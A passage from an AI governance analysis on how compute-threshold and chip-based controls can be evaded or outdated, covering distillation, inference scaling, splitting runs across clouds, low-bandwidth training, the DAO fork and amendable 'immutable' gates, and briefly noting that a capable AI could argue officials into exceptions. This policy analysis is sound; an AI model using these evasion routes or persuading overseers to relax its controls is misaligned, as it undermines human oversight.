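| Reuse | A smaller model learns from a larger one and gains abilities that its own training compute wouldn't suggest |
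| Expansion | A developer trains a model below the line and enlarges it afterwards |
| Inference | The finished model spends more compute on each answer, so its abilities grow without further training |

Reuse is especially difficult to cover because the larger model may never go on sale. A rule that applies only to models on the market would then miss the larger model because nobody sells it and the smaller one because it is below the threshold.

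Counting the compute of every ancestor would catch some of these cases. But it would raise hard questions, such as how much of a large model's training compute to count toward each of the hundred small models that learned from it. Ansari cites Jones on how hard it is to say what counts as a distinct model when developers repeatedly refine prototypes or combine several systems. It is also unclear which compute should count for models that activate only part of their network for each token.

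Stronger cryptography wouldn't close any of these gaps. A tamper-proof chip could count every operation in a training run and correctly attest to a total of 9 × 10²⁴, but the resulting model could still be as dangerous as those above the compute threshold.

Using extra compute at inference is probably the most serious loophole for rules tied to training, because it has no natural upper limit and can happen years after a model's release, on someone else's machines. Ansari finds almost no research on governing it through hardware.

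### Limits on links between chips

Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. One proposal would therefore let chips communicate at full speed only within an authorised group, and limit communication outside it to less than 1 gigabyte per second. This would slow large clusters without affecting ordinary uses that need few chips.

The limit assumes that training needs constant fast communication, but newer methods need much less. In these methods, each group of chips trains separately for a while and then shares its changes. Ansari cites research suggesting that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these runs, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only every 38 minutes.

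At two bytes each, 10 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes, so sending them over a single link at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 20 seconds, less than 1% of the 38 minutes of training between exchanges. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 33 minutes, nearly as long as that training. The limit would still be a burden at that size, but more links or better compression would reduce the burden.

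Nobody yet knows whether these methods can keep up with the frontier, so a limit on link speed might remain useful for the largest runs. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing. If engineers built a limit into the chips now, a later discovery could make it too loose, and tightening it would require new chips.

A developer can also make a training run harder to measure by dividing it among cloud companies so that each sees too little to report. Ansari cites an analysis in which the training run for BLOOM, a 2022 model, could in theory appear as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each, for a total of 5.8 × 10²³. Cloud companies could detect this by pooling their records, but they would have to share confidential information about customers, and the records would not cover any machines the developer owned.

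### The closing window for chip governance

All the hardware designs depend on very few companies being able to make advanced chips. In 2023 the only ones were TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Their governments could require every new chip to contain a licence check or a meter. If many other countries learn to make comparable chips, buyers who dislike the requirement can buy from those countries instead.

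Ansari estimates that this window will close around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. Given the development times above, an off-switch begun in January 2027 would be in enough chips by mid-2032 at the earliest and January 2035 at the latest. Even the fast project would finish slightly too late in the pessimistic scenario, while the slow one would finish about a year before the window closes in the optimistic scenario.

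These dates come from scenarios, and assessments of China's chip industry vary widely. Ansari cites one in which the industry is generations behind in some areas and another in which its chips are approaching recent Western designs. Better training methods also shorten the window, because they let developers do more with older chips and smaller clusters.

Rules can also make themselves obsolete sooner. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls encourage the rival country to develop its own chips, while lax ones let smuggling continue. A government that used chip licences aggressively would likewise give its customers a reason to find another supplier.

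### The dilemma of permanence

These examples suggest that somebody must be able to update the rules. *Governable AI* relies on this when it assumes that officials can write adequate rules. But the power to update a rule is also a way to defeat it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule relies on facts that hold when its authors write it, such as how much compute a dangerous ability needs.
2. Some of those facts will change while the rule is in force.
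3. A rule that nobody can change will therefore become wrong.
4. If a rule can change, somebody must have the power to change it.
5. The wrong people may get that power, whether by theft, bribery, persuasion or a lawful change of government.
6. The wrong people may therefore change any rule that can change.

Some rules are much more likely than others to become outdated as the facts change. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is based on the state of technology in a particular year. The rule "An agent may not edit its own log" depends very little on current technology and could stay useful for decades, though it would need updating if agents started keeping records in a form that nobody had thought of as a log.

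An outdated rule is not always dangerous. An old compute threshold may just create paperwork for ordinary developers, while someone who captures the rule file could remove every restriction at once. But people notice a hostile amendment more easily than gradual drift, because it leaves a signature and a date.

The argument also assumes that designers can choose between the two kinds of rule, but some rules meant to be permanent turn out to be changeable.

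### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain network. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it, and no manager could edit the code. In spring 2016 investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million. On 17 June someone used a flaw in the program to move about a third of the ether, some 3.6 million, into a separate fund they controlled.

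In a narrow sense the system worked, because the network ran the program exactly as written. The attacker didn't need to steal a key or break any cryptography. The investors had wanted a program that paid each member only that member's share, but the code they had accepted allowed a member to take more.

Nobody could change the program, so Ethereum's developers released new software for the network it ran on. This software contained a one-off exception that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July 2016. A minority objected that the change defeated the point of unalterable code and kept running the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

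So the rule lasted only as long as the people running the layer below it agreed to keep it. Similarly, if a gate for AI agents runs on ordinary servers, the administrators can replace the gate even if nobody can amend its rule file. A rule in a chip's circuitry is more permanent, since changing it means replacing the hardware.

The rescue also depended on the DAO's own rules, which locked the diverted ether for several weeks and gave people time to argue, write the software and install it. If a model's weights leaked, people would have no such time to respond.

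People still dispute whether the override was right. It returned the money, but it also showed that enough pressure could change a supposedly final result. There was no procedure agreed in advance for who could make that decision or on what grounds. Designers who expect overrides would do better to write the procedure before an emergency.

### Aegis's "immutable" policy

Mazzocchetti calls the policy file in Aegis the Immutable Ethics Policy Layer and lists it among the parts that cannot change after the system is created. Yet in the same paper, a quorum can amend it if the new policy's hash is published and the system establishes a new root of trust.

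The policy is therefore hard to change secretly, which is useful, but it is not immutable. Mazzocchetti writes that a governed system can never act outside "the law it was born with", but after an amendment it can lawfully do things the original policy forbade. An auditor who wants to know what rules applied last March needs the version history as well as the current hash.

Aegis also lists the gate's own code as immutable. Taken literally, this would make any bug in it permanent. A quorum can approve changes to other parts, including "operational thresholds". The gate releases an output only if the output's estimated uncertainty is below a set threshold. If that threshold is adjustable, a quorum could raise it until almost every output passed, without changing the policy.

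### Ways to let a rule change

Designers have several ways to reduce one side of the dilemma without giving in completely to the other.

| Method | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | An old rule that stays in force by neglect | Opponents only have to block the renewal |
| Scheduled review | Slow drift that nobody notices | The facts change faster than the reviews |
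| Formula instead of a fixed number | Delay in updating | The trend behind the formula changes |
| Fixed core with adjustable parameters | An attack on the main protection | Extreme parameter values make the core meaningless |
| Delayed amendment | Secret or hasty changes | A necessary correction also has to wait |
| Human override | Cases that the authors didn't foresee | Exceptions become routine |

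A rule with an expiry date needs a default for what happens if it expires before anyone renews or replaces it. If the restriction lapses, a developer who dislikes it can lobby to delay the decision until then. If all governed work stops, a deadlocked committee can shut down an industry. A better default is often to keep the old rule for a limited time and require human approval for the most dangerous actions.

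How often a threshold should be reviewed depends on how fast the quantity it measures changes. If frontier compute grows fourfold each year, a threshold set at the frontier will equal a quarter of frontier compute after one year and 1/64 after three. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations and review it periodically. The increase alone would offset about 20 months of growth at that rate.

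Reviews also take time. Sharma contrasts the proposed gate with audits that take 14 to 30 days to put a new policy into force. For the 5,000 medical agents in Sharma's example, a 14-day delay means 168 million recommendations made under the old policy. The change might not affect some of these, so the figure measures exposure rather than errors.

A formula avoids that delay, but it has to track some measure, such as the compute used by frontier models or the compute needed for a given ability. If the EU's compute threshold rose fourfold a year to keep pace with the frontier, after four years it would be 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations, over 16,000 times the compute then needed for the ability it originally marked. If the threshold instead fell with the compute needed for that ability, it would be about 1/16,000 of the frontier and would cover a great many harmless models. Ansari cites Puri's warning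 that lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous systems would disrupt much academic and business use.

No single compute threshold can solve both problems. A regulator could let the threshold rise with the frontier to identify large models whose abilities nobody yet knows, and test smaller models directly for particular dangers. Ansari also concludes that compute rules will eventually need to be combined with tests of capabilities or outputs. Adding these tests gives up some of the simplicity that made compute attractive, because a chip can count operations far more easily than it can detect a dangerous ability.

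Formulas can also go wrong suddenly. One fitted to OpenAI's loss figures for 2022 to 2025 would have predicted a fall of 0.022 a year and been wrong by a factor of seven within months. A formula therefore needs an alarm that triggers a human review when measurements leave the expected range.

A fixed core might require outside approval before anyone releases a model, while the tests for approval change every few months. To stop someone from setting the pass mark to zero, the core can limit how far each parameter may move in a year. That limit must be loose enough to allow for real change. For example, a compute threshold that can only double each year would fall behind if frontier models' compute use grows fourfold.

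Delays work best when they are shorter for adding a restriction than for removing one. A new restriction could take effect within hours, while removing one could take weeks. Attackers could still misuse fast restrictions to stop legitimate work, so an emergency restriction should expire unless a larger group confirms it. Who votes on amendments and how many must agree matter as much here as for any other change.

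Human override is similarly asymmetric, since letting a doctor stop an action that the rules permit is usually safer than letting the doctor approve one that they forbid. Sharma's gate refers clinical judgements to a person when the rules can't settle them. The EU Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. This corrects for capable models that needed little compute, but only if the Commission finds out about them.

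### The case for rigid rules

Flexibility is most dangerous when people have strong reasons to want an exception. A developer close to a major advance stands to lose billions by waiting. A government may believe that a rival will get there first. Under such pressure, officials may sincerely conclude that the rule no longer fits, and a capable AI system could give them persuasive arguments for that view.

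Repeated requests raise the chance that a developer gets an exception. If each of ten requests has an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval is about 65%. One approval is enough for an irreversible act such as publishing a model's weights. If a gate has no procedure for exceptions, the developer has no official to persuade but can still try to replace or bypass the gate.

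Under Pachocki's common limits, developers would agree now to stop at a certain loss until monitoring improved, and would reach it after investing heavily in the next model. If they could then renegotiate the limit by themselves, it would constrain them least when it was hardest to obey. But a limit that nobody could revise might keep them waiting after a better measure had shown the danger to be small, or let them continue because it missed danger that came from reinforcement learning.

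Rigid rules are also easier for others to check. A rival state can compare a fixed hash with the one it agreed to, but with a rule that has many parameters and exceptions, it has to keep judging whether each change was fair. That predictability can be worth some loss of accuracy, especially between parties who don't trust each other.

The case for cryptographic or structural enforcement is strongest for narrow rules about irreversible acts, when new technology is unlikely to change what the rule's terms mean and a wrong refusal causes little more than delay. It is weak for rules based on numerical proxies such as training compute. For those, a sensible compromise is to settle in advance what evidence would justify a change and who must confirm it. A developer who wants a looser limit would then have to produce that evidence, and couldn't simply point to the drawbacks of waiting.
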